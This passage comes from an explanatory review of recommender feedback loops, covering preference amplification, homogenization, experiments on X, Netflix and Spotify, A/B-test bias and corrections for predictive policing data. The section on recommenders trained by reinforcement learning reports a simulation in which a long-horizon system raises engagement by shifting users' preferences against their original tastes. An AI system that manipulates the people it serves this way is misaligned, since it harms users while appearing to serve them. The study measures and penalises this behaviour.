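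Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), three of whom worked at Facebook, object to a different assumption in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a user's reaction to one item carries no information about similar items, but recommenders depend on that information. Kalimeris and colleagues describe the user by a short list of features u and each item by a list x. The system estimates the probability of a click as σ(s), where the score s = uᵀx, and adjusts u after every reaction.

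In their model, the user's preferences are always somewhat stronger than the system predicts. If the system expects a user to like an item with a probability of 67 per cent, a moderately suggestible user likes it with a probability of 83 per cent. The system raises its estimate, and the user's probability of liking the item rises above it again. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, provided the items vary in every direction, the length of u increases at every step unless the user starts with no preferences at all, in which case none develop. In simulations with film and song ratings, the items separated into those the user almost always liked and those the user almost never liked.

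The proof is less damning than it looks. A quantity that always increases can do so ever more slowly, and Kalimeris and colleagues leave open how fast this one grows. They also assume that the extra enthusiasm fades as an opinion becomes firm, and has practically vanished at a predicted probability of 95 per cent. The conclusion also depends on defining the user's true preference as the system's estimate plus a push outwards. A system that learns from such a user's clicks will almost inevitably keep moving its estimate outwards.

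Dean and Morgenstern keep preferences bounded from the start. A user's preference p and an item q are arrows of length 1, and the user's liking for the item is the cosine of the angle between them. After each showing the preference becomes

p + η (pᵀq) q, rescaled to length 1

so a liked item attracts the preference and a disliked one repels it. If the system keeps showing one item, the tangent of the angle shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 60 degrees from an item, and so likes it only half as much as possible, is 34 degrees away after ten showings and 9 degrees away after 25. The liking has by then risen from 0.5 to 0.99.

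Maximising a user's enjoyment is almost trivial in this setting, because the system only has to pick an item the user mildly likes and repeat it often enough. If the system gives each user the item nearest their tastes, users with similar tastes converge on the same item and lose their differences, rather than the whole population splitting into two camps. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*.

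They also found that showing a mixture of items can keep a preference nearly fixed. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, no recommender with a finite catalogue can do this. Suppose two items lie 30 degrees from a user's preference, one on each side, and the system shows them equally often at random. Their pulls cancel, and the preference stays close to where it began. This works only because the items are related, and it fails if each item is more than 45 degrees from the preference. The result also assumes that users become less impressionable over time and that the original preference is known, though the system has to infer it from reactions that are already changing it.

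### Recommenders with a reason to change people

The recommenders described so far do not gain by planning to change a user's tastes, but one trained by reinforcement learning might. Such a system learns by trial and error to maximise total engagement over many steps, and it may get more engagement by moving users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose choices were more predictable in some regions of preference than in others, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. They compared a short-sighted recommender, a long-horizon one, and a long-horizon one penalised during training for moving preferences.

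The table gives the value of the items users chose, measured in three ways: by their preferences at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
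| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system did best by the measure a platform would normally use. But judged by users' initial preferences, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting loss of engagement slight, but it was 30 per cent relative to the unpenalised version.

Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a stand-in for how tastes would develop naturally. The stand-in may not be a good one, since random recommendations also shifted interests in Jiang and colleagues' simulation. Carroll and colleagues also designed their experiment to give the long-horizon system something to exploit, and they write that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice.

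### Changed preferences and changed behaviour

It is hard to measure whether recommendations change users' preferences, because clicks depend on what a service offers as well as what users like. If a service doubles the number of cooking videos it offers, a user may watch twice as many without liking them any more than before. Evidence of a changed preference would be the user choosing differently from the same options, or answering a survey differently.

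A change in users' behaviour may come from the recommender even when it outlasts its original cause. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a platform's temporary social-good campaign. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The evidence, including a lasting shift in which categories filled users' feeds, suggests that the recommender had learned from behaviour during the campaign, and that persuasion or novelty alone did not cause the effect. Someone who saw only the users' clicks could easily have concluded that the campaign had changed their tastes.

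A Facebook experiment by Kalimeris and colleagues can be read similarly. They selected users for whom borderline nudity made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week, and for half of these users they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth. Over three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group, the treated users saw less and less of this content and interacted up to 2 per cent more with what they did see. If exposure had given them a strong taste for such videos, showing them fewer should have reduced engagement. The gain suggests that the system had overestimated how much these users wanted the videos, rather than changed their tastes.

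In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly measured attitudes to gun control and the minimum wage. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, one version mostly recommended videos from the same side as the last one watched, and the other offered an even mix. The slanted version changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but it had no substantial effect on their opinions. The fourth experiment showed people sequences of increasingly extreme videos, and it did not radicalise them either.

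These sessions had about five videos and lasted 15 to 30 minutes, which is too short to test for slow drift. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, five showings could raise the chance of a click from 62 to 63 per cent at most. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of long exposure, or effects on small groups of vulnerable users.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a month-long experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, which replaced the personalised feeds of two million users with randomly chosen posts while six million others kept theirs. Users with random feeds saw 27 per cent fewer posts attacking minorities and spent 35 per cent less time on the platform. But they became 18 per cent more likely to share such a post when they saw one, and those who had previously seen the most went looking for posts the feed no longer supplied. Those who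 had previously seen few saw about 13 a month instead of 10, but didn't share more. A survey of over 8,000 users found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and was precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

Kalra estimates that a 1 per cent fall in exposure to hateful posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16 per cent, which allows a rough test of whether the feedback loop would run away. Suppose the algorithm shows hateful posts in proportion to how many a user shares. If something raises exposure by 10 per cent, sharing rises by about 1.5 per cent, which raises exposure by another 1.5 per cent, and so on, until exposure levels off about 12 per cent above its starting point. For exposure to keep growing, a 1 per cent rise in exposure would have to increase sharing by at least 1 per cent. Kalra's model assumes that users' underlying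 tastes are fixed, so the estimate isn't independent evidence that they are, but it does suggest that a month of exposure has a modest influence on sharing.

Removing an algorithm may also fail to reveal its effect, because people it changed years ago need not change back within a month. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks, regardless of which they had used before.

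Switching the algorithm on moved political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off had no significant effect on these attitudes. This could explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from replacing algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may react differently, although adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry.

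The effect persisted partly because users had changed whom they followed. Those who got the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds would then have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who switched the algorithm off would have gone on seeing posts from the people it had introduced. Users' attitudes did change, not only the posts they were shown, but the changed feeds may be sustaining those attitudes.

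So ranking can influence opinions over a few weeks. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a six-month experiment with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, tested alternative rankings designed to influence opinions for the better, and reports less polarisation without a loss of engagement. Neither experiment shows interests reinforcing themselves, which would drive apart people who start on opposite sides, like the two users at 0.6 and 0.4 in the table. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in the feeds of both Democrats and Republicans, and Gauthier and colleagues found practically no effect on partisanship or on hostility between the parties. The shift in attitudes seems to have come from Republicans and independents, who were already receptive, which fits the idea that people move towards content they like. But Democrats barely moved, whereas in Dean and Morgenstern's model content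 they disliked would have pushed them further away. The sample was too small to establish whether the groups really differed.

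## When recommendations narrow what users see and choose

A recommender can narrow what people watch or buy even if their tastes don't change, because it learns from choices it helped cause. Chaney and colleagues call this problem *algorithmic confounding*. Users' tastes affect what they choose today, but also what the system recommends today, because its recommendations depend on their earlier choices. A platform that models a choice without accounting for what it recommended attributes the choice entirely to taste.

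In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, users weigh an item's appeal against its place in the list. An item's score is its appeal multiplied by n^−0.8, where n is its place, so an item in second place scores 57 per cent of what it would score in first. If a user values a thriller at 0.5 and a documentary at 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the thriller is listed first, the thriller scores 0.5 and the documentary 0.46, so the user picks the thriller. If the documentary is listed first, it scores 0.8 and the thriller 0.29, so the user picks the documentary. When the thriller is listed first, the platform trains on a record of this user choosing a thriller over a documentary, and it will probably rank thrillers higher next time. Viewing figures therefore depend on an item's prominence as well as its appeal, much as crime counts depend on where police patrol as well as on how much crime occurs.

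Confounded data can also mislead researchers who compare recommenders. Chaney and colleagues point out that test data from a platform favour algorithms similar to the platform's own. MovieLens, a research website, recommends films by *collaborative filtering*, which finds patterns in the behaviour of many users. Tests on its widely used data sets will therefore probably overstate how well collaborative filtering works.

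### Four kinds of narrowing

Claims that recommendations narrow people's choices can refer to four things. *Individual diversity* is the range of items one user consumes, and *collective diversity* is the range all users consume together. *Popularity concentration* is the share of all consumption that goes to the most popular items. *Homogenization* means that users' choices become more alike.

Suppose four listeners each play 12 songs a day, counting repeats. At first, each plays two favourites six times each, and nobody else plays those songs. The table compares this with three possible changes: everyone gets the same four-song playlist, the listeners split into two pairs and the two people in each pair share the same two favourites, or each listener plays one favourite 11 times and the other once.

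| | Songs per listener | Songs played by anyone | Top song's share of plays | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 8 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Same playlist for everyone | 4 | 4 | 25% | 1 |
| Two pairs | 2 | 4 | 25% | 0.33 |
| Heavy repeats | 2 | 8 | 23% | 0 |

Overlap here is the *Jaccard index*, the number of songs both listeners played divided by the number that at least one of them played. The shared playlist doubles individual diversity and halves collective diversity. With heavy repeats, popularity is almost as concentrated as with the playlist, but no two listeners share a song. In the two pairs, each listener matches one other exactly and shares no songs with the remaining two, so the amount of homogenization depends on which listeners are compared.

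Researchers often measure inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if every item gets the same number of plays and approaches 1 if one item out of many gets nearly all of them. With heavy repeats, the Gini coefficient of each listener's plays rises from 0 to 0.42, even though the number of songs stays at two. A study would therefore find a clear loss of individual diversity if it used the Gini coefficient, but no change if it counted songs.

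Overlap also rises when people consume more. If two people each pick 100 songs at random from 1,000, they share ten on average, an overlap of about 0.05. If each picks 200, they share 40, and the overlap is 0.11. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) adjusted for this effect among people who took up Spotify. These new users listened to a wider set of music, which by itself would make them more similar. After the adjustment, taking up Spotify made listeners less alike, and the difference grew over time. The result covers the whole service, including its huge catalogue, so it does not isolate the effect of the recommendations.

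### Retraining in a simulated community

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users over 100 steps, with ten new items at each step. (The paper also mentions 1,000 steps, but its training schedules add up to 100.) Every user chose one item per step and never chose the same item twice. Users were good judges, knowing on average 98 per cent of an item's value to them in advance. The researchers averaged their results over ten random seeds and compared six recommenders:

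- *Popularity* ranks items by how many users have chosen them and gives everyone the same ranking.
- *Content filtering* looks for items with attributes like those of the user's earlier choices.
- *Matrix factorization* infers hidden features of users and items from everybody's choices.
- *Social filtering* uses the choices of people connected to the user.
- A *random* recommender and an *ideal* one, which knows how much each user would truly enjoy each item, serve as comparisons.

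In the single-training version, users chose among new items for 50 steps, then the recommender trained once and made recommendations for another 50 steps. In the repeated version, the recommender first trained after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90.

To measure homogenization, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the person the recommender treated as most similar. They calculated the overlap between the two users' choices, then subtracted the same pair's overlap under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes ought to choose some of the same things.

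After a single training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated training, overlap rose above the ideal under every recommender except the random one, and the excess kept growing. Users paired at random also became more alike than under ideal recommendations. This effect was strongest under the popularity recommender and weakest under content filtering, with matrix factorization and social filtering in between.

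The extra similarity brought no corresponding gain in users' enjoyment. Users who got less enjoyment, relative to the ideal, also tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour. Chaney and colleagues take this as a sign that homogenization can harm some users by steering them to worse choices. A poor model of the user could also explain both the lower enjoyment and the greater overlap. If a recommender treats somebody with unusual tastes as a mainstream user, that person will get mainstream items, enjoy them less and overlap more with others.

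Matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users to a similar degree, but matrix factorization distributed consumption more unequally across items.

The comparison between single and repeated training does not fully isolate confounding. A recommender trained once could only recommend items from the first 50 steps. Since nobody chose an item twice, users gradually used up its best suggestions and came across newer items only through random insertions. This may partly explain why overlap fell again. A cleaner test would retrain both versions at every step, but train one on choices users made without recommendations.

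Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from the published description and ran 400 trials per recommender instead of ten. They found the same general pattern, with much more homogenization under repeated training and little difference between the random and ideal recommenders. So the original result was probably not due to chance in the ten trials or a programming error. But the description left some details open, such as whether a new item inserted into a user's list stayed there. Lucherini and colleagues tried many possible versions and chose the one whose results came closest to the original, so their replication does little to test whether the result depends on those details.

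Lucherini and colleagues also had creators adapt by making more of whatever users had just chosen, whereas new items in the original simulation came from a fixed distribution. Every creator began with a broad range and narrowed it over time. This happened even under random recommendations, so users' choices were enough to cause it, but creators narrowed their range further with the popularity and social recommenders. The researchers conclude that users became more alike too, yet they report that the average distance between two users' choices increased, which suggests the opposite.

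### Why diversity can rise with adoption and fall over time

Some studies find that recommendations broaden what each person consumes but make consumption across all users more concentrated, a combination known as the diversity paradox. Others find that individuals' choices narrow as well. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, tried to explain the disagreement with simulations based on real purchase and listening records.

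One data set covered 1,021 Amazon customers and 1,448 items, and the other 366 Last.fm listeners and 9,254 artists. The simulations spanned two years and used eight recommenders, which were retrained every month. At each choice, a user picked from the recommender's list of 20 items with probability η, the *adoption rate*, and otherwise chose independently. The researchers tested adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, with five runs each.

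At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had more diverse listening under every recommender. On Amazon, the effect on individual diversity was small and varied between recommenders, but collective diversity generally fell as adoption rose. With the SpectralCF recommender, the Gini coefficient across all items rose from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Overlap between Amazon users more than doubled under three of the eight recommenders, while on Last.fm it rose by at most 15 per cent.

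Barlacchi and colleagues followed users from month to month and found that individual diversity fell steadily in both data sets, with every recommender and at every adoption rate.

Both results can be true because they use different comparisons. Suppose the Gini coefficient of a typical user's consumption rises from 0.50 to 0.60 over two years without recommendations, and from 0.40 to 0.50 with them. At the end, users who follow recommendations have more diverse consumption than those who do not (0.50 versus 0.60), but less diverse consumption than they had at the start (0.40). In this example, adopting recommendations lowers the coefficient but does not change how fast it rises.

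Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline to the feedback loop and call the apparent gains in individual diversity illusory. But they report the decline at every adoption rate they tested, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommenders cannot be the whole cause. One likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40 per cent of the options from the most popular items, 40 per cent from what the user has bought or played most often, and only 20 per cent from unfamiliar items. Under this rule, habit and popularity can narrow a simulated user's choices even without recommendations.

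Some of the measured decline may also come from the measure itself, because each user's Gini coefficient covers only items in that user's history. Someone who buys coffee three times out of four and tea otherwise has a Gini coefficient of 0 after one purchase and about 0.25 after many, although their habits never changed. If the histories accumulate, as the definition suggests, some decline would appear even if users' habits stayed the same. The gains from adoption also don't necessarily mean that users discovered more items. On Last.fm, SpectralCF lowered the Gini coefficient mainly by spreading plays more evenly among artists whom users already knew.

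The case against recommenders is stronger for collective diversity on Amazon, where popularity initially concentrated faster when adoption was higher. In one comparison using SpectralCF, raising adoption from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee purchases by 36 per cent, while purchases of the other items shown fell by up to 86 per cent.

Much of this concentration, however, probably came from the recommenders' design and would have occurred without repeated retraining. In an accuracy test before the simulation, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7 per cent of the Amazon items, or about 25, while DCN-V2 covered 4 per cent and BPR 7 per cent. The other five recommenders covered between 39 and 71 per cent. The three with the lowest coverage later had the sharpest losses of collective diversity and the largest increases in overlap. If a thousand users take everything from the same 25 items,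 their purchases will become alike even if nobody retrains the model. A comparison with a recommender that trained once and then stayed fixed would show how much the feedback loop added to the concentration.

### Recommenders that generate item codes

Most of the recommenders described so far score every item and show those with the highest scores. A *generative recommender* represents each item as a short sequence of codes and produces the codes one at a time, much as a language model produces words. The first code usually picks out a broad group of items, and later codes narrow it down. Since many items share a first code, a feedback loop could favour a whole group at once, but it could also leave more variety within that group.

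In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, with two conventional ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec. They used Amazon data from about 4,900 users for office products and about 19,400 for toys and games. A language model simulated each user. In each of 15 rounds, it picked one of five recommended items, and the recommender then retrained on all users' choices.

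The table shows the average overlap between two users' recommendations after the last round. Two lists of five items have an overlap of 0.11 if they share one item and 0.25 if they share two.

| | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER (generative) | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec (generative) | 0.064 | 0.057 |

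Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products support this, and the range of categories in each user's recommendations tended to shrink more slowly under the generative models. The results for toys are less clear, since OneRec ended with more overlap than either conventional model. Popularity concentration generally increased under all four models. In toys and games, the Gini coefficient for how often each item appeared in recommendations rose from 0.60 to 0.91 with SASRec. TIGER's was already 0.93 in the first round and reached 0.97, while Mamba4Rec's finished lowest, at 0.76.

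The generative models also came to use a narrower range of item codes. For office products, TIGER's ten most common first codes, which represent broad groups of items, accounted for 27 per cent of its recommendations in the first round and 87 per cent in the last. The final codes, which distinguish between similar items, kept much more of their variety, so users could still see different products even as the model drew them from fewer broad groups. In toys and games, larger models kept more variety in their final codes. After 15 rounds, the largest version of OneRec, with 3 billion parameters, still used 233 of 256 possible final codes, while the smallest, with 0.5 billion, used 70. The benefit of size was weaker for office products.

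These simulated users could not search for something else or leave without choosing, so every new record came from a recommendation. That makes the loop stronger than on most real platforms. The language model also revised each user's profile every five rounds, so the results combine confounding with any changes in users' preferences. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not check the simulated choices against real behaviour. They advise against treating the effect sizes as estimates for real platforms.

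Simulation let Chaney and colleagues hold tastes fixed and compare every recommender with an ideal one, which no platform can do because it does not know its users' true tastes. But the size of the effects they found depends on assumptions about how users choose, how often they look beyond the recommendations and how quickly new items arrive.

Results from simulation studies of recommenders are also hard to combine. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that these studies vary so much in method, and report their methods so sparsely, that they are difficult to interpret, generalise or replicate. Of 15 simulation studies that Lucherini and colleagues surveyed, 12 used custom software, and the studies were very inconsistent in what they measured.

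### Experiments on real platforms

The largest recent experiment found a slight broadening. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group received every improvement Netflix made to its recommender during that time, and the other kept the earlier version. The improved version showed fewer titles from the most popular 5 per cent and more from the rest of the more popular half. The less popular half gained hardly anything.

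The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share of the total and adding up the squares. This index fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays. Among subscribers with the improved version, the number of distinct titles played rose by 1.2 per cent, total plays by 0.62 per cent and viewing time by 0.37 per cent. Individual and collective diversity therefore both increased a little.

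Aridor and colleagues explain the shift by how much data the system has on each title. When a recommender has little data on a title, it tends to recommend something popular instead. A better algorithm can use the same data to predict who would like a moderately popular title. Hits gain little because the system can already predict who will like them, and the least-watched titles have too little data or too few potential fans to benefit. On this account, some popularity concentration results from weak prediction, and better prediction reduces it.

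All the authors worked at Netflix, which benefits from evidence that its recommendations do not crowd out smaller titles. The random assignment and large sample still make the result hard to dismiss, and none of the changes to the recommender targeted titles by popularity. But the experiment measures two months of improvements to a system that had already been learning from its own recommendations for years, so it does not show whether those years had narrowed what people watched.

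*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) presents a statistical model of Netflix viewing, which the researchers checked against a randomised experiment. They estimate that replacing the recommender with random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 per cent and hardly increase the diversity of viewing. If so, the current recommender narrows viewing only slightly compared with random recommendations, though the estimate depends on the model.

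*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized experiment with podcast recommendations on Spotify. One group received recommendations based on their music listening history, and the other saw podcasts that were popular with people of similar demographics. Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.9 per cent. Barlacchi and colleagues list the experiment among studies in which recommendations reduced the diversity of what each person consumed, while Aridor and colleagues cite it as evidence that personalization can spread total consumption across more products. Personalization could therefore make each listener's podcasts more alike while increasing the differences between listeners.

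According to Barlacchi and colleagues, a randomised retail experiment by Lee and Hosanagar found that individual shoppers explored more, but total demand became more concentrated. This is the original form of the diversity paradox, and it resembles the shared playlist in the four-listener example.

Some of the conflict may come from the comparison groups. The Spotify control group saw popular podcasts, which already pushes listeners towards the same few, so nearly any personalised list would spread listening more widely. The Netflix control group had a personalised recommender that was only slightly worse. Neither experiment measured what people would have chosen without recommendations. The products also differ. A shopper can easily buy something new from every department, while a listener's music taste may point to only a few kinds of podcast.

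Studies also measure diversity differently. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) define it by how similar the songs a person plays are to each other. Somebody who plays 500 songs from one genre has low diversity by this definition but high diversity by a simple count of songs. Barlacchi and colleagues cite this research as evidence that recommendations reduce listening diversity over time. That need not conflict with the finding that people on Spotify play a wider set of music.

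### A week of data that changed two months of recommendations

None of these experiments tracks how the data from users' choices affects later recommendations. The short-video experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* comes closest. For one week in 2022, a large Chinese platform gave a small ranking boost to videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and it stopped for each user once one such video appeared in their feed. The average user saw about 400 videos a day.

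Users in the treatment group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app during those hours instead of going to bed. Eight weeks after the campaign, the difference was still 3.6 per cent. The share of gaming videos in their recommendations rose by 3.9 per cent, from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent, and stayed there for the next eight weeks. The share of videos about books fell by 2.4 per cent. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment tended to gain the most.

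The researchers' explanation is that, before the campaign, the recommender underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content and showed them too little of it to correct the estimate, much like the video service's mistake with film B. The boost produced new data, which the system used to revise its estimates. In this case the feedback loop seems to have corrected an earlier narrowing, but some categories gained at the expense of others, so the feed did not simply become broader.

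Only 18 per cent of the treatment group saw a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. If seeing a reminder caused the entire difference in late-night use between the groups, it nearly doubled such use among the people who saw one because of the boost. That effect is remarkably large for a clip of under 30 seconds, even with help from the recommender, which is a reason to treat the result with caution.

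### Why a short trial cannot isolate the loop

Platforms usually test a recommender by assigning users at random to the new or the old version. If both versions train on data from all users, each learns from choices that the other prompted. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error in the comparison *symbiosis bias*.

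When two recommenders train on shared data, the one that would do worse alone can score higher in a trial. Suppose a video service gives half its viewers a greedy recommender, which always offers the film that currently looks better, and the other half an exploring version, which offers one viewer in ten the film that looks worse. Both versions train on everyone's data. Film A looks better at first, but the exploring version soon supplies enough data for both to rank film B, the better film, first. From then on, 60 out of 100 viewers finish their film with the greedy version and 59 with the exploring one, because it now offers film A to one viewer in ten. If the service had used the greedy version alone, it would have kept offering film A, and only 50 out of 100 viewers would have finished.

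In symbols, let Y(z, d) be the average outcome with algorithm z when it has trained on data d. The platform wants to know

Y(new, d_new) − Y(old, d_old)

where d_new is the data that would exist if everyone used the new algorithm, and d_old the data if everyone used the old one. In an ordinary trial, both algorithms train on the same mixture. As *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) explains, this mixture matches neither d_new nor d_old. If the new algorithm favours long videos, for example, the old one trains on more long videos than it would have if it had run alone.

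Brennan and colleagues found signs of the bias in a large platform's test of two algorithms, which assigned each country to one or the other. The new algorithm gave more prominence to recently published content. Countries that kept the old algorithm engaged more with this content if their users had previously consumed much the same items as users in countries that got the new one. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes the same mechanism, in which one group's activity on recent items becomes training data for the other group's recommender.

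Sharing training data also weakens any narrowing that the new algorithm would cause alone. If a tenth of users receive it, only about a tenth of the new training data comes from its recommendations. The short-video experiment could still detect a lasting change because that platform infers a separate profile of each user's preferences from that user's own behaviour. A population-wide loop, such as a hit becoming more popular because the system recommends it to everyone, would affect both groups, so comparing them would largely miss it.

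A trial's length also limits what it can measure. Both groups start with a model trained on the same history, so any narrowing that earlier recommendations caused is present in both. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, homogenization kept growing as the recommender retrained, and Barlacchi and colleagues followed 24 monthly rounds. In a 60-day trial, a system that retrains monthly would complete only two rounds. One that retrains daily would complete 60, but two months of new data may have little effect on a model trained on several years of data.

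Platforms can reduce symbiosis bias by training each algorithm only on data from its own group. Brennan and colleagues warn that this introduces a different error, because recommenders perform worse with less data, and the smaller group is affected more. Platforms can avoid this imbalance by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving out all other users. They can also cluster users who consume similar items and assign each cluster to one algorithm, which limits how much useful data crosses between the groups.

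Training each group's recommender only on that group's data would show only how two feedback loops differ. To measure the effect of the loop itself, one group's recommender would have to retrain as often as the other group's, but on choices that its own recommendations had not shaped, and the trial would have to last for many rounds. A platform would need to collect those choices by showing some users random items and accept the resulting loss of engagement.

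## Ways to correct or prevent the loop

The remedy for a degenerate loop has to address the mechanism that causes it. A police force can correct its data for patrolling one area nine times as often as another, but it cannot use its records to detect crime in an area that nobody visited.

| Problem | Possible remedies |
|---|---|
| The records over-represent the cases the system chose | Filtering or weighting the records |
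| The system has stopped observing some cases | Exploration |
| Nobody knows how far the loop has distorted the model | Comparison with randomly served traffic |
| Residents report crime unequally, or officers detect it unequally | Independent measurement, such as victim surveys |
| The system has changed people's tastes | Less repetition, new items, penalties for shifting preferences |

### Discarding records from the busier area

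Ensign and colleagues designed a filter for discovered incidents. When an officer finds an incident, the force keeps the record with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would have gone to the other area that day.

Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, but the force sends 90 per cent of its patrols to A and 10 per cent to B. If every visit turns up one incident, 100 visits produce 90 records from A and 10 from B. To correct the imbalance, the force keeps a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's. This leaves nine from each area, which matches their equal crime levels, but only 18 of the 100 records remain.

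The filter also works when crime rates differ. If A receives a share x of the patrols and a visit yields a incidents in A or b in B, the force adds these numbers of records on an average day:

A: x · a · (1 − x)  B: (1 − x) · b · x

In the urn model, the force draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new ball only if the two draws have different colours. If x is the share of balls for the first area, and a and b are the two areas' discovery rates, the expected numbers of new records per patrol are ax(1 − x) and bx(1 − x). New records therefore come in the ratio a to b on average, however patrols are split between the areas.

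Ensign and colleagues simulated this 1,000 times over 1,000 days, giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. The first Oakland area ended up with all the patrols when the filter wasn't used, but its share appeared to converge to the correct 56.7 per cent when it was.

The filter is slow if the force keeps all its old records. Starting from the Oakland counts, the urn gains about 1.6 balls a day, and the first area's excess share takes about 21 months to halve on the average path. Discarding old records speeds up the correction, just as it sped up the runaway. But with 1 per cent decay the urn holds only about 160 balls, so the share keeps varying by around five percentage points. If an area loses its last ball, the filter cannot bring that area back.

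The same filter worked on PredPol in simulation. Ensign and colleagues filtered the incidents before feeding them into the software, keeping each one with a probability equal to the other region's share of predicted crime. Over 300 simulated years, the predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio, though they were still quite noisy. Because this method doesn't change the software, a department could use it without access to the vendor's code.

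Reported incidents need no filter, because they arrive regardless of where the officer went. If the force filters the incidents its officers discover and adds all reports unchanged, the urn settles at the true split. Ensign and colleagues also give extra weight to reports from the unvisited area. In the two-area model, combining this weighting with the filter overcorrects slightly, and the first Oakland area settles at 55.2 per cent instead of 56.7. In their simulations, the corrected version again appeared to converge to the true rates, but an error of that size would be hard to see in such noisy results.

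Ensign and colleagues expect the method to extend to many areas, but they anticipate difficulties with very small probabilities. One option is to keep every record from the least-visited area, half the records from an area visited twice as often, and so on. If a hundred areas have equal crime and the least-visited one has a 0.1 per cent chance of receiving a patrol, the force keeps a tenth of its records, or a hundredth if that chance is 0.01 per cent.

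### Giving rare observations more weight

The filter discards information that officers spent time collecting. Horvitz and Thompson published a method in 1952 that instead keeps every record and weights it by one divided by its propensity. Statisticians call this *inverse-propensity weighting*, and Ensign and colleagues describe their filter as a variant of it.

Let p be the probability that an officer visits an area on a given day, and λ the average number of incidents the officer would find there. The force records pλ incidents a day on average, because it finds nothing on days without a visit. If it gives each recorded incident a weight of 1/p, the average becomes pλ/p = λ. In the example with equal crime, A's 90 records count as 90/0.9 and B's 10 as 10/0.1, so both areas come to 100. The filter keeps a record with probability 1 − p, which is the weight 1/p multiplied by p(1 − p), and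 p(1 − p) is the same for both areas.

Dividing incidents by visits, as in the Oakland example, is nearly the same as inverse-probability weighting, but uses the actual number of visits. Weighting is more flexible because it also works when no two cases are alike. A lender that approves some applicants at random can multiply each borrower's training loss by 1/p, where p is the probability that the borrower would be approved. On average, the total then equals the loss over all applicants, including those the lender refused.

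However, weighting doesn't create information. Suppose an area has a 10 per cent crime rate and the force estimates that rate from 1,000 days of weighted records, with at most one visit a day:

| Chance of a visit | Weight per incident | Expected finds | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100 | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 3.1 points |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 10 points |

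In the last row, officers have a 37 per cent chance of finding nothing in 1,000 days, which would give an estimated crime rate of zero. One find would give an estimate of 10 per cent, and two would give 20 per cent. Analysts often cap large weights to avoid such jumps, but this brings back some of the bias. A cap of 10 would lower the average estimate for this area to 1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate.

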